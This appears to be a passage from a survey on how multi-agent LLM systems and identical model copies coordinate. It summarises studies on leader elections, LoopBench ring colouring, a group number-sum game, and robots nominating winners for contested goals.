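Names can also make it harder for agents to elect a leader. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) ran elections among 9 to 25 agents from three to five model families. In each round, every agent voted for a candidate and sent its vote with a short message to two others. A candidate needed at least 75% of the votes to win, and the group failed if nobody had won after 20 rounds.

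In some runs the prompts also included each agent's family. The agents then tended to side with their own family, although they gained nothing by it. Elections took about 1.4 times as many rounds and 1.8 times as much text, and with 12 or 25 agents the success rate fell by about 15%. The agents still sided by label when the researchers shuffled the labels between agents or replaced them with colours.

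Even the runs without family labels were not anonymous, because an agent can only vote for a candidate it can identify. A unique name can identify a single winner, but several agents share a family name, so it can only narrow the choice to a group.

### Waiting, switching and settling down

Over repeated rounds, copies might come to act differently because their histories differ, as two players of the XOR game do after their first success. *LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) arranged 3, 5 or 11 copies in a ring and had each copy choose one of two colours in every round, aiming to avoid matching its neighbours. With an odd number of agents, at least one pair of neighbours always matches. In a ring of three, the best result is two agents with one colour and one with the other, which in effect makes the third agent a leader.

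If all the agents start with the same colour and switch whenever they match a neighbour, they switch together forever. Copies of OpenAI's o3 often escaped this loop. Their private notes, which the program fed back to them each round, came to include rules such as waiting one turn to see whether the neighbours would resolve the conflict. Copies of the much smaller GPT-4.1 Nano almost never escaped it.

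The o3 agents scored between 57.5 and 72.5, depending on the ring, on a scale where 0 means no improvement on the starting colours and 100 means the best possible colouring in every round. A simple program in which each agent updates its colour with probability 0.3 scored between 75 and 83.2, but the o3 agents were better at keeping a good colouring once they found it.

A rule to wait one turn can break a tie only if some agents adopt it earlier than others. If they all adopt it at once, they all wait and then all switch. The LoopBench agents could differ in this way because they ran at temperature 1 and because every prompt contained the agent's own number and its neighbours' numbers. In a small extra test, GPT-5.1 explicitly used the numbers, proposing that the agent with the smallest number switch while the others stay. That rule is sound for numbered agents, but we can't tell from either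 experiment how anonymous copies would do.

Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, studied how roles develop without names. In their game, 2 to 17 players each submit a number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. Players don't see one another's numbers, but after each round they all learn whether the total was too high or too low, and in some games by how much.

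Suppose three players' numbers add up to 30 less than the target. If each player adds 30, they overshoot by 60. They could instead each add 10, or one could add 30 while the other two keep their numbers the same. Human groups often moved towards the second solution. In large groups, 19% of people kept the same number throughout a game, which gave the others a stable total to work with.

None of the model groups contained a player that did this. Most agents kept changing their numbers and usually overcorrected as a group, so the total swung back and forth around the target. Giving the agents different random seeds didn't produce lasting roles, and changing the temperature made little difference. The models in this comparison were fairly old, including DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Extra training that rewarded a smaller model for keeping its number made it switch less, but that reward alone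 doesn't teach a group which members should keep theirs.

### Turning a conflict into an agreement

Since copies are much better at matching than at differing, a designer can have them agree on a plan. The designer asks each robot which robot should take a contested goal, instead of asking whether it will take the goal itself. If they all name the same robot, their identical answers give them different roles.

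Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, tested this with two to six simulated robots that had to reach different goals on a grid. Each robot's copy of a language model ranked the goals, and the robots exchanged these rankings once. If several robots wanted the same goal, each copy independently nominated a winner. If the copies disagreed, the robots waited a step and the copies tried once more with the candidates listed in reverse order. After a second disagreement, the simulator drew the winner at random.

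The trials with seven open-weight models produced 8,511 conflicts, most of them between two robots. With five of the models, the robots agreed on a winner at the first attempt in more than 90% of conflicts, and with Gemma 4 12B they did so in 99%. Robots running Llama 3.1 8B agreed in only 60.6%, not far above the 50% that two robots would reach by nominating at random. They resorted to the random draw in 16.3% of conflicts, while those running Gemma 4 12B never used it.

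The nominations were usually good as well as consistent. In one example, robot 1 is 3 steps from the contested goal and 5 from a second goal, while robot 2 is 4 steps from the contested goal and 8 from the second. A rule that always favours the lower number sends robot 1 to the contested goal, so robot 2 needs 8 steps to reach the other. If both copies nominate robot 2 instead, both robots finish within 5 steps. For all seven models, the average finishing time was 0.28 to 2.76 steps shorter with nomination than with the lower-number rule.

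Unlike anonymous agents, these robots had numbers, which a copy needed to name a winner, and their distances to the goals usually differed, which gave the copies a reason to prefer one robot. The temperature was 0, and the robots in a conflict got the same prompt except for the line that said which robot was answering. The robots had to give the same answer in this task, so that line could only do harm, and it probably caused most of the disagreements.

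The final random draw also relies on the robots' numbers, since the simulator drew once for the whole group and picked a numbered robot. Separate robots could do the same without a simulator if they all started a random number generator from one agreed seed, because each would then calculate the same winner.
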